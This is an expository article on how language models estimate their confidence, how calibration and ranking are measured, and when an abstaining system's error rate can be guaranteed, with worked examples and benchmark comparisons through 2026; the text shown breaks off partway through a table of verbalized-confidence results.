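# Calibrating and prompting language models for confidence, and why neither guarantees reliable abstention

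## Confidence, calibration and abstention in a language model

A large language model is a program that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Question-answering systems built on such models produce fluent answers whether or not the answers are true, and readers often cannot tell from the wording that an answer is false. Researchers have therefore looked for a confidence score that would show how likely each answer is to be correct. With a good score, a system could answer when the score is high and abstain when it is low, withholding the answer and returning something like "I don't know".

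How far anyone could rely on a system that abstains when its confidence is low depends on what makes its confidence score good. The score might match the accuracy observed on a test set, it might only rank right answers above wrong ones, or it might come with a proof about how often the system errs when it answers. A system can have one of these properties without the others.

### From tokens to answers

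A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the model converts the text so far into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token, either the most probable or a random draw, appends it, and repeats the step until a stop token comes up. The probability of a whole answer y, made of T tokens, to a question x is the product of the probabilities at each step:

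P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

The answer to a multiple-choice question is a single token, A, B, C or D, and its probability can serve directly as the confidence score. Free text is harder because the same answer can be worded in several ways. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model asked for the capital of France, which may answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". If these strings have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.15, the model has put a total probability of 0.95 on the same answer, although no single string has a probability above 0.50. Longer wordings also tend to get lower probabilities because more token probabilities, each below 1, are multiplied together.

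Adding up the probabilities of all the wordings is not feasible in general. Geng, Cai and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models* that the number of possible outputs grows exponentially with length. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* that the token probabilities are also often skewed, both by the rule for picking tokens and by reinforcement learning from human feedback, a later stage of training that rewards responses people prefer.

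One way round the problem is to define confidence over meanings. Nakkiran and colleagues use a function B that sorts every output string z into a class of equivalent answers, and they define the model's confidence in class k as the total probability of the strings in it:

confidence in k = Σ P(z | x), summed over all z with B(z) = k

In practice, one estimates the sum by sampling. If the model answers the same question ten times and seven of the answers amount to "Paris", the estimate is 0.7. A second language model usually groups the answers by meaning, which can introduce errors. The method needs only the text of the answers, which is useful because commercial services often do not expose token probabilities. However, it measures agreement between answers, and Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) note in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*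 that a model can give the same wrong answer in every sample.

Many papers use uncertainty instead of confidence. Hu and colleagues distinguish confidence, which is an estimate for one specific answer, from uncertainty, which describes how widely the model's probability is spread over all possible answers. Methods for deciding when to abstain often use low uncertainty in place of high confidence, but an uncertainty value need not lie between 0 and 1 and is not a probability of being correct.

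### Calibration, ranking and the error rate among answers

A confidence score is calibrated if, for every value q,

P(answer is correct | score = q) = q

If a model is calibrated, 70% of the answers it scores 0.7 are correct. The other 30% are wrong, and calibration does not remove them. Calibration also depends on which questions people ask, so a model might be calibrated on trivia and overconfident on arithmetic.

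Scores vary continuously, so a test set will rarely contain many answers with exactly the same score, and nobody can check the formula value by value. The usual substitute is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts N answers into M bins by score, takes the gap between average score and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin Bₘ by the number of answers |Bₘ| in it:

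ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |accuracy(Bₘ) − mean score(Bₘ)|

The result depends somewhat on how one draws the bins. Here is an invented test of 100 questions, in which all answers in a bin have the same score:

| Bin | Answers | Score | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40 | 0.95 | 36 | 4 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Middle | 40 | 0.75 | 24 | 16 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Low | 20 | 0.40 | 6 | 14 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

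The ECE is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.10. The scores are too high in every bin, by ten percentage points on average.

Ranking quality is separate from calibration, and its standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The table has 66 correct and 34 wrong answers, which gives 66 × 34 = 2,244 pairs. The correct answer scores higher in 36 × 30 + 24 × 14 = 1,416 of them, and 612 are ties, so AUROC is (1,416 + 306) / 2,244, or about 0.77. A value of 0.5 would mean that the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 that every correct answer outranks every wrong one. Changing the three scores to 0.90, 0.60 and 0.30 would reduce the ECE to zero but leave AUROC unchanged, because the order of the answers stays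 the same.

The answer rate and the selective error describe what a user of an abstaining system experiences, which the previous two numbers do not. The answer rate, which papers call coverage, is the share of questions the system answers. The selective error, or selective risk, is the error rate among those answers. If the system in the table answers only when the score is at least 0.9, its answer rate is 40% and its selective error is 4/40, or 10%. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 doubles the answer rate to 80% and raises the selective error to 20/80, or 25%. If the system answers every question, its selective error is 34%. The two figures should be reported together because a system can usually improve one by worsening the other. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a system that always abstains has an answer rate of zero and no defined selective error.

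### When abstaining pays

Where the threshold should lie depends on how bad an error is. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an error cost λ points and an abstention earn 0. If the probability that the answer is correct is p, the expected value of answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × λ

Answering is at least as good as abstaining when this is zero or more. Rearranging gives p(1 + λ) ≥ λ, and so

p ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

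If the penalty for an error equals the reward for a correct answer (λ = 1), the system should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. If the penalty is nine times the reward (λ = 9), it should answer only when its probability of being right is above 9/10.

The rule is much older than language models. C. K. Chow, who worked on machines for recognizing printed characters, derived the best rule for a fixed rejection penalty in a 1957 paper, according to the history in *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019). *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) set out the optimum rule and a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. A few months later, *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) restated the rule for two classes: a case is rejected whenever the larger class probability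 falls below a threshold set by the relative penalties for error and rejection. Chow counted losses instead of points, but the arithmetic is the same. Compared with a correct answer, an error loses 1 + λ points and an abstention loses 1, so one should abstain when the probability of error exceeds 1/(1 + λ).

The rule has since appeared in prompts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that test instructions tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a target t, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a mistake, or 9 points when t = 0.9.

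In the rule, p is the actual probability of being correct, but the system has only a score. With λ = 9, a score of 0.95 in the table's high bin implies an expected gain of 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points per answer, or 20 points over 40 answers. The actual accuracy in that bin is 0.90, so the 40 answers yield 36 − 4 × 9 = 0 points, and five percentage points of overconfidence are enough to eliminate the expected gain. For a user with a high λ, small errors near the top of the scale matter far more than the average gap that ECE measures.

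Often nobody can choose a value for λ. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, mention the decision to disengage a car's autopilot as a case where meaningful costs are hard to set. The alternative is to fix a limit on selective error and answer as many questions as the limit allows. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that if the underlying probabilities are known, the best strategy under this formulation is, like Chow's, a threshold on the probability of error. The threshold can differ from Chow's because his rule applies to each question separately, whereas selective error is an average over the questions answered. Suppose a system answers 50 questions at 98% accuracy and 50 at 86%. Its selective error is 8%, within a limit of 10%, but with λ = 9 the second group loses 20 points, so the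 system would have done better to abstain on that group.

### What a formal guarantee states

A formal guarantee on abstention is a proved statement about the threshold. One chooses a limit α on the selective error and a tolerance δ for failure, then uses a labelled sample (held-out questions whose answers people have marked right or wrong) to set the threshold. The guarantee is that

Pr(selective error ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

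The selective error inside the brackets is the true rate over the distribution of future questions, not the rate on the labelled sample or any other test set. The probability outside the brackets is over random draws of the labelled sample, which determines the threshold. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, if a hundred teams each drew their own sample and followed the procedure, on average at most one would get a system that errs on more than 5% of the questions it answers.

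Geifman and El-Yaniv stated a guarantee of this form for image classifiers, and Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *COIN*, did so for question answering with language models. Both guarantees require the labelled and future questions to be independent draws from the same distribution. Geifman and El-Yaniv assume nothing about the quality of the confidence score, which need not be calibrated or even good at ranking answers. However, a poor score may leave few questions the system can answer within the limit.

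A good benchmark result does not guarantee a low selective error. The system in the table made 4 errors in 40 answers at its highest threshold, a selective error of 10%. A system whose true selective error is 20% would do as well or better on 40 answers about 8% of the time. Even if the threshold had been fixed before anyone saw the data, the smallest limit that an exact binomial calculation supports at δ = 0.05 is about α = 0.21, roughly twice the observed rate. Researchers usually try several thresholds on the same data and report the one that looks best, which weakens the evidence further. A low ECE does not help either, because it is also an estimate from one finite sample and does not limit the error rate among answered questions.

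Some proofs establish less than the statement above. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, control the selective error on average over both the labelled samples and the future questions. This average can stay below α even if some labelled samples produce thresholds with an error above α, so a team has no guarantee about the particular threshold it uses. Even the stronger form limits only the error rate across all answered questions, not the rate for one topic or one user, and it no longer holds if the distribution of questions changes.

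### The survey by Geng and colleagues

Much of the vocabulary for confidence scores in language models appears in a survey by Geng and colleagues, posted in 2023 and published in 2024. They divide methods of estimating confidence by what the user can see. White-box methods need access to the model's token probabilities or internal states, which they sometimes combine with an analysis of meaning. Black-box methods need only the generated text, and include asking the model to state its confidence, comparing repeated answers, and using the token probabilities of a second, accessible model.

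Geng and colleagues also divide calibration methods by task. In generation, where the model writes free text, the methods they describe aim either to improve the text or to make the model express doubt more accurately. In classification, where the model chooses among fixed labels or options, the methods mostly correct biases, such as a preference for a certain label or for an option in a certain position. Much of what the survey calls "calibration" therefore has little to do with deciding when to abstain.

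Geng and colleagues discuss abstention as an application, under the heading of ambiguity detection and selective generation. They write that a reliable model should refrain from answering ambiguous or unanswerable questions, and they cite several methods for this but test none of them. The first limitation they list is "No experimental benchmarks", and they note that the field lacks a systematic benchmark for comparing calibration methods.

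The survey by Geng and colleagues also gives no bound on selective error. Its main text includes a metric for abstention, the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, but this only summarizes results on a test set. Its appendix covers ways of estimating confidence in classifiers and of calibrating them during or after training, but contains no guarantee in terms of α and δ. The survey cites no work on conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that turns heuristic scores into statements with proved error rates. Most of the scores it describes could still be used to obtain a guarantee, because Geifman and El-Yaniv's proof works for any score that can rank answers. A developer would also need a labelled sample from the questions the system will actually receive, and a procedure for choosing the threshold that accounts for sampling error.

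## Benchmark tests of confidence from probabilities, internal states and repeated answers

To test a confidence score on a benchmark, researchers run a model on a fixed set of questions, mark each answer right or wrong, and compare the marks with the scores. The grader may be an exact match with a reference answer, a second language model or, for code, a set of unit tests. If two scores rate the same answers, the comparison shows which has better ranking quality and which is better calibrated on that dataset. It does not show how either score would do with another model, prompt or set of questions, and it does not guarantee any upper limit on selective error.

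Results for the same confidence score can differ widely between tests. Two recent tests used TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers, and scored confidence by sequence probability, the probability of the whole answer. Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, measured an AUROC of 0.841 for the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, an open model from Meta. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, measured 0.597 for a model of the same family and size. The first value indicates that the score ranks correct answers above wrong ones well, while the second is little better than chance. The two teams ran separate test pipelines, and the cause of the gap is unclear.

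### Token probabilities

Sequence probability is the cheapest score, because the model computes the token probabilities anyway while it writes the answer. To correct its bias against long answers, researchers often replace the product of the T token probabilities with their geometric mean:

length-normalized probability = exp((1/T) × Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))

If an answer has ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, the product is 0.35 and the normalized value is 0.90. However, averaging can hide a doubtful word. Suppose nine tokens of another answer have a probability of 0.99 each, while the tenth, a date, has a probability of 0.30. The product is 0.27, but the normalized value is 0.88, almost as high as for the first answer, even though the second answer is correct only if the date is.

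The benefit of normalization varies by model. Ou and colleagues found that it raised AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.676 to 0.710 for the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, but only from 0.597 to 0.606 for the 3-billion-parameter Llama. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, it seemed to help Qwen3 (0.561 to 0.638) and hurt the smallest Llama (0.585 to 0.520). With so few problems, the margin of error on each HumanEval figure is about 0.05, so these differences may be due to chance.

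When the answer must be one of a few labels, correcting for the probability assigned to invalid answers can matter more. A model asked a yes/no question might give "Yes" a probability of 0.45 and "No" 0.05, and spread the rest over tokens that are not valid answers. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) divide the probability of the chosen label by the total for all valid labels, which here gives 0.45/0.50 = 0.90. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, this raised AUROC from 0.457 to 0.788 for the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open model from Google. For GLM-4, a Chinese open model, AUROC barely changed, from 0.833 to 0.826.

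All of these scores measure how probable a text is under the model. If the training data repeat a misconception, the model may assign the wrong answer a high probability, and neither normalization nor division by the valid labels will lower its score relative to a correct answer.

### Internal states

As a model processes text, each of its layers turns every token into a long vector of numbers, the hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that takes one of these vectors, h, and predicts whether the answer will be correct. In its simplest form it computes

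p = σ(w · h + b)

where the function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the researcher fits the weights w and the constant b on questions whose answers people have already marked. Once fitted, a probe adds almost nothing to the cost of an answer. However, it requires access to the hidden states, which rules out most commercial services, and it requires labelled examples before it can produce any score at all.

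An early example is P(IK), the probability that "I know", which Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2022. They trained a language model to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly, so a system can use the score to abstain before generating anything. However, every answer to the same question gets the same score. If a model answers a question correctly in 70% of attempts, its right and wrong attempts both get a score of 0.7. They also found that P(IK) was less well calibrated on new kinds of tasks. Any probe has this problem to some degree, because it learns from the errors in its labelled examples and may give a high score to a different kind of error.

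Recent comparisons provide little evidence on whether probes justify the extra training they need. Ou and colleagues' survey lists P(IK) and several later probes and classes them as resource-intensive because of this training, but their experiments include none of them. Hobelsberger and colleagues did not test one either. In a related experiment, Nakkiran and colleagues trained a small add-on to predict, from the question alone, how a model's own sampled answers would be distributed. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, models whose distributions were easy to predict tended to be better calibrated. The add-on never had to predict the correct answer, so the experiment tests an explanation of calibration and does not provide a score for individual answers.

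### Repeated answers

A developer without access to a model's internals can compute a confidence score from repeated answers. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread over the groups. A smaller model usually judges whether one answer implies another, and two answers go in the same group if each implies the other.

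Suppose that a model answers the question "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times. Six answers mean Canberra, three mean Sydney and one means Melbourne, whatever their exact wording. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the semantic entropy is

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

H would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning, and ln 10, or 2.30, if each had a different meaning. This version counts the answers in each group, so it needs only their text. The original method, as Ou and colleagues describe it, weights each group by the probabilities of its answers, so it also needs token probabilities.

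Semantic entropy measures uncertainty about the question, so it would still be 0.90 if six answers had meant Sydney and three Canberra. SelfCheckGPT, a method from 2023, scores a single answer instead. The system generates an answer to return, samples several more, checks how consistent each is with the first, and combines the results. In the example, "Canberra" would get a score of about 0.6 and "Melbourne" about 0.1.

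Hobelsberger and colleagues used another variant, the average similarity over all pairs of answers. Ten answers form 45 pairs, of which 15 + 3 = 18 agree in the example, so the average is 0.40, below the 0.6 share of the most common answer. Such a score tends to underestimate the probability of being correct, even when it ranks questions well. This may partly explain why the score averaged 0.38 on TriviaQA in their test, while the model's accuracy was 0.51.

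The main drawback of sampling repeated answers is the extra computation. Ten answers require roughly ten times as much generation as one, and checking every pair in both directions requires up to 90 comparisons by the second model. Small samples also give noisy estimates. If a model gives a particular answer 60% of the time, that answer's share of ten samples has a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points.

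More samples give a more precise estimate of how often the model gives each answer, but they do not help detect errors that the model repeats. If all ten answers had been "Sydney", the semantic entropy would be zero and the agreement perfect, exactly as for a correct answer. A model that says "Sydney" 95% of the time will do so in all ten samples in about 60% of cases.

Models can also be underconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers per question and found this in models without post-training when they reasoned step by step through maths problems. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, but it made up too small a share of the samples to reflect that accuracy. A system that abstained when agreement was low would have withheld many correct answers.

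### Surrogate models and hybrids

When a commercial service doesn't provide the probabilities of its model's answers, a developer can pass the question and answer to an open model, called a surrogate, and compute how probable the answer is under that model. This takes a single pass through the surrogate and no further calls to the service. The score is informative only if questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. Errors that both models make get a high score, and a correct answer that only the stronger model can produce may get a low one.

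Another option is to train an auxiliary model to predict correctness from the text of the question and answer. In *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) tested one such method, APRICOT, on three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and four datasets. Its AUROC was between 0.41 and 0.54, no better than chance overall. They used the default settings and acknowledge that tuning for each task would probably have improved the results. On real search queries answered by GPT-4.1-mini, APRICOT had an ECE of only 0.011 but an AUROC of 0.504, so its scores were well calibrated but useless for choosing which questions to answer.

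Hybrids combine several signals. CoCoA, which Vashurin and colleagues proposed in 2025, multiplies the improbability of an answer y by its average disagreement with M further samples. In the version that Hobelsberger and colleagues tested, the uncertainty is

U(y) = −log P(y | x) × (1/M) Σᵢ (1 − s(y, yᵢ))

where s is the similarity between two answers, from 0 to 1. If "Canberra" has a probability of 0.10 and disagrees with 40% of the samples, its uncertainty is 2.30 × 0.4 = 0.92. CoCoA needs both token probabilities and repeated answers, so it has the access requirements of the one and the cost of the other. And because it multiplies them, an answer that every sample repeats has an uncertainty of zero however improbable it is. For high-risk uses, Hobelsberger and colleagues suggest taking the larger of the two terms instead, which would lower the answer rate but let through fewer doubtful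 answers.

### Comparisons since October 2025

An October 2025 evaluation by Hobelsberger and colleagues compared these scores on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. It used 500 questions each from TriviaQA, BoolQ and GSM8K, and 310 from SQuAD 2.0, whose questions are about a supplied passage. The table omits the scores that the model stated itself. Agreement is the average pairwise similarity of five separately sampled answers.

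| Dataset | Sequence probability: ECE / AUROC | Agreement: ECE / AUROC | CoCoA: ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.203 / 0.673 | not reported | 0.160 / 0.687 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.122 / 0.836 | 0.149 / 0.758 | 0.062 / 0.844 |
| TriviaQA | 0.147 / 0.841 | 0.134 / 0.793 | 0.167 / 0.841 |
| GSM8K | 0.104 / 0.838 | not reported | 0.081 / 0.786 |

Hobelsberger and colleagues conclude that CoCoA is the most reliable overall. It had the lowest ECE of these scores on three datasets but the highest on TriviaQA, and plain sequence probability ranked answers better than CoCoA on GSM8K. The agreement score is also not fully comparable with the other two, because on TriviaQA 51% of the answers used for it were correct, compared with about 61% of those used for the others.

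The ECE values need particular caution. Sequence probability and CoCoA scores could not be read directly as confidence, so Hobelsberger and colleagues rescaled them to run from 0 to 1, using the minimum and the 98th percentile of the evaluation set. The same answer would get a different score if it were evaluated with another set of questions. Rescaling hardly affects AUROC, because the order of the scores stays almost the same, but it partly determines ECE. On BoolQ, the rescaled sequence probabilities gave an average confidence of 59%, while 79% of the answers were correct.

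They also tried the rule that matters for abstention, and accepted an answer only if its CoCoA score was above 0.8:

| Dataset | Error rate if all answered | Answer rate | Errors among accepted answers | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 21.0% | 32.8% | 15 of 164 | 9.1% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 11.0% | 72.3% | 9 of 224 | 4.0% |
| TriviaQA | 39.2% | 52.8% | 34 of 264 | 12.9% |
| GSM8K | 32.0% | 38.8% | 21 of 194 | 10.8% |

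Abstaining reduced errors substantially on every dataset. But the same threshold produced a selective error of 4% on one dataset and 13% on another, so a developer could not have predicted the error rate from the threshold. If a user gives each correct answer one point and deducts nine for each error, the accepted TriviaQA answers would score 230 − 34 × 9 = −76 points, whereas abstaining on everything would score zero. Hobelsberger and colleagues also removed the questions that SQuAD 2.0 deliberately includes but the passage does not answer, so the SQuAD result excludes the questions that most call for abstention.

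Ou and colleagues compared 21 methods on five models in June 2026. When the models answered directly, two scores based on the pairwise similarity of repeated answers had the best average rank over the four smaller models. One of these, Deg, reached an AUROC of 0.836 on TriviaQA with the 3-billion-parameter Llama, against 0.833 for SelfCheckGPT and 0.814 for semantic entropy. With DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, Deg fell to 0.573 on the same dataset and SelfCheckGPT to 0.479. A stronger model may give the same answer in nearly every sample even when it is wrong, so agreement would do little to separate right answers from wrong ones. If that explains the drop, results from small models will overstate how well agreement works with large ones.

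Results can also depend on whether the model writes out its reasoning before answering. When the smallest Qwen3 answered GSM8K questions without any working, it got nearly all of them wrong, and Deg had an AUROC of 0.457. When it wrote out its reasoning first, AUROC rose to 0.884 and ECE was only 0.045. On the programming problems, Deg's AUROC went from 0.546 without reasoning to 0.603 with it, a difference within the margin of error.

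For commercial models, the tests by Mbacke and colleagues in August 2026 are more informative. They generated 21 answers to each question and computed semantic entropy and two related scores. With the full-size GPT-4.1, the best of the three scores had an AUROC of 0.769 on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, and 0.709 on real search queries, but only 0.645 and 0.653 on two multiple-choice datasets. Even on SimpleQA, it ranked the wrong answer above the right one in nearly a quarter of pairs. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from whichever score did best on each test. Mbacke and colleagues give no ECE for the scores, which are not probabilities. All three comparisons cover only models released in 2025 or earlier, not the strongest models of late 2026.

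### How post-training changes token probabilities

A base model has only learned to predict text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and reason. Supervised fine-tuning continues to train the model to predict text, but on examples of good responses. Reinforcement learning rewards responses that succeed, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to favour the better of two responses.

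One reason to expect base models to be calibrated is that training penalizes them for giving low probability to the text that actually followed. Nakkiran and colleagues consider a model that puts 70% of its probability on one meaning in cases where that meaning is right only 60% of the time. Shifting some probability away from that meaning would lower the penalty, so a model that has made all such simple improvements should be calibrated. They proved that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no improvement of this type is possible. They assume that training gets a model to this point, and they support the assumption with partial theory and experiments. The argument does not cover reinforcement learning or DPO, which optimize different objectives.

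The question dates back at least to OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which Nakkiran and colleagues cite as evidence that base models are calibrated on the next token. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 0.96 were correct 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were correct only 55% of the time. Two models can therefore differ widely in accuracy at similar probabilities, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of post-training.

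In over 650 evaluations, Nakkiran and colleagues found that nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered without step-by-step reasoning, including models with under a billion parameters. Many post-trained models were overconfident. Among three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the base and supervised fine-tuned versions were both better calibrated than the one that had also gone through DPO. Because Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence over meanings, the loss of calibration affects agreement between repeated answers as well as the probabilities of single tokens.

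Xie and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the training methods by further training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with each method on the same data. On the four tasks with fixed labels, where the score comes directly from token probabilities, supervised fine-tuning lowered average ECE from 0.16 to 0.02 and raised average AUROC from 0.79 to 0.86. ECE also fell slightly with reinforcement learning, to 0.14, and with DPO, to 0.12, while AUROC hardly changed, although Xie and colleagues write in their abstract that both methods degraded confidence. They attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy without making the scores less extreme. The experiment is good evidence that supervised fine-tuning can repair calibration on familiar tasks, since the extra training used the benchmark tasks themselves. Because the starting model had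 already gone through reinforcement learning, the results are weak evidence about what reinforcement learning does to a base model.

For models that reason at length, it also matters when one measures confidence. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three variants of an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on the same maths problems. The first learned from a larger model's correct solutions (supervised fine-tuning), and the second learned from rewards for correct answers (reinforcement learning). The third wrote its own solutions while the larger model supplied target probabilities for every token (on-policy distillation). They then measured confidence before, during and after the reasoning on four sets of competition-style problems.

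The score measures how concentrated the model's prediction is at each step. It is the average of −log p over the k most probable tokens, so it is high when one token dominates and the others are very improbable. With k = 2, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.69, while 0.98 and 0.01 give 2.31. The AUROC below shows how well the score, measured before any reasoning, predicts whether a majority vote over the model's answers will be right. The other columns compare an ordinary majority vote with a vote among only the 10% of solutions with the highest average score.

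| Training | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, ordinary vote | Accuracy, most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Reinforcement learning produced the worst score before reasoning, an AUROC of 0.320, which means that the model was usually more confident about the problems it went on to fail. A system that abstained on low-confidence problems at that point would do worse than one that abstained at random. After reasoning, the same model's confidence was the most useful for identifying correct solutions. On-policy distillation produced the most informative early confidence, but on the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model became more confident in wrong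 solutions than in right ones in the later part of the reasoning.

During reasoning, supervised fine-tuning gave the clearest benefit. When Li and colleagues cut off low-confidence solutions until only 30% of the usual tokens remained, accuracy on the same AIME problems rose from 18.8% to 26.9%. However, each year's AIME set has only 30 problems, and the study tests one small model on mathematics alone. Li and colleagues report no ECE in their main results, so these changes reflect ranking, not calibration.

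## Benchmark tests of confidence obtained by prompting

A developer can also ask the model for a confidence score. Researchers call the score verbalized confidence if the model replies with a number or a phrase. This adds only a few tokens to an answer and works with any service that returns text. However, a model writes "90%" because those tokens are probable at that point, and nothing in the procedure ensures that 90% of such answers are correct. Only tests on marked answers can show how closely the scores match the model's actual accuracy.

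### Ways of asking

The table gives short sample requests for the earlier question about Australia's capital:

| Method | Sample request | Confidence score |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric confidence | "Name the capital and give the chance, from 0 to 100, that you are right." | The stated number |
| Verbal scale | "Name the capital, then choose one: almost certain, likely, even odds, unlikely." | A number assigned to the phrase |
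| Several guesses | "List four possible answers with a probability for each." | The highest probability |
| Reasoning first | "Think the question through in steps, then answer and rate your confidence." | The stated number |
| Second-turn rating | "The answer given was Canberra. How likely is it to be right?" | The number in the second reply |
| P(True) | "Suggested answer: Canberra. Is this (A) true or (B) false?" | The probability of the token for "true" |

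A verbal scale needs a number for each phrase, which can come from a survey of how people understand the phrase or from how often answers with that phrase are correct in a labelled sample. Asking for several guesses borrows from psychology, where people become less overconfident if they consider alternatives first. One version of the reasoning-first prompt asks for a confidence in each step and multiplies them, so five steps at 0.95 give an overall confidence of 0.77.

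Unlike the other methods, P(True) never has the model state a confidence. The software reads the probability of "(A)" and, as with other fixed labels, can divide it by the total probability of the two valid replies. The wording of the original answer matters less than it does for sequence probability, since the score comes from a single token. P(True) requires access to token probabilities, so Geng and colleagues list it among the white-box methods and verbalized confidence among the black-box ones. With a text-only service, one can ask the true-or-false question several times and count the replies.

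### First results in 2022

Researchers first obtained verbalized confidence by training a model to state it. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) fine-tuned OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about 10,000 problems, mostly addition and subtraction. Each example contained a problem, GPT-3's own answer, and a confidence equal to GPT-3's accuracy on that type of problem. These labels were crude because they ignored differences in difficulty within a type. If GPT-3 usually fails at multiplying two-digit numbers, even 10 × 10 = 100 gets a low confidence.

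They then tested the model on two other kinds of arithmetic, using the mean squared error between confidence and outcome, also called the Brier score:

Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (scoreᵢ − outcomeᵢ)²

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. On questions with several correct answers, such as naming a prime below 100, the model's stated confidence scored 0.220. The probability the model assigned to its answer scored 0.374, and a constant confidence chosen on the training problems scored 0.341. On multiplication and division, stated confidence did no better than the constant (0.155 against 0.153), and the answer probability did best, at 0.104. Lin and colleagues conclude that calibration generalized reasonably well, but the multiplication and division results give little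 support for that conclusion. They also found that 50 examples in the prompt worked almost as well as fine-tuning, which suggested that prompting alone might be enough.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) introduced P(True) and the P(IK) probe in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They had base models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters answer trivia, arithmetic, maths and programming questions, then asked each model whether its own answer was true. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding twenty worked examples helped, mainly by improving calibration rather than the ranking of right answers above wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own answers before it judged one of them also helped, especially when answers were short.

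With the largest model, answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were correct far more often than answers in general. Kadavath and colleagues also found that models had more trouble judging their own answers than answers from smaller models. Any answer a model produces is necessarily one it rates as plausible.

### Two studies from 2023

Chat models made it possible to ask for a confidence without any training. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested five of them on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 from SciQ (school science) and all 817 from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. The table shows the ECE for GPT-4:

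| Score | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ten sampled answers | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| One stated number | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Four guesses with probabilities | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |
| Verbal scale, numbers from a survey of 123 people | 0.051 | 0.148 | 0.241 |
| Verbal scale, numbers from labelled answers | 0.056 | 0.028 | 0.082 |

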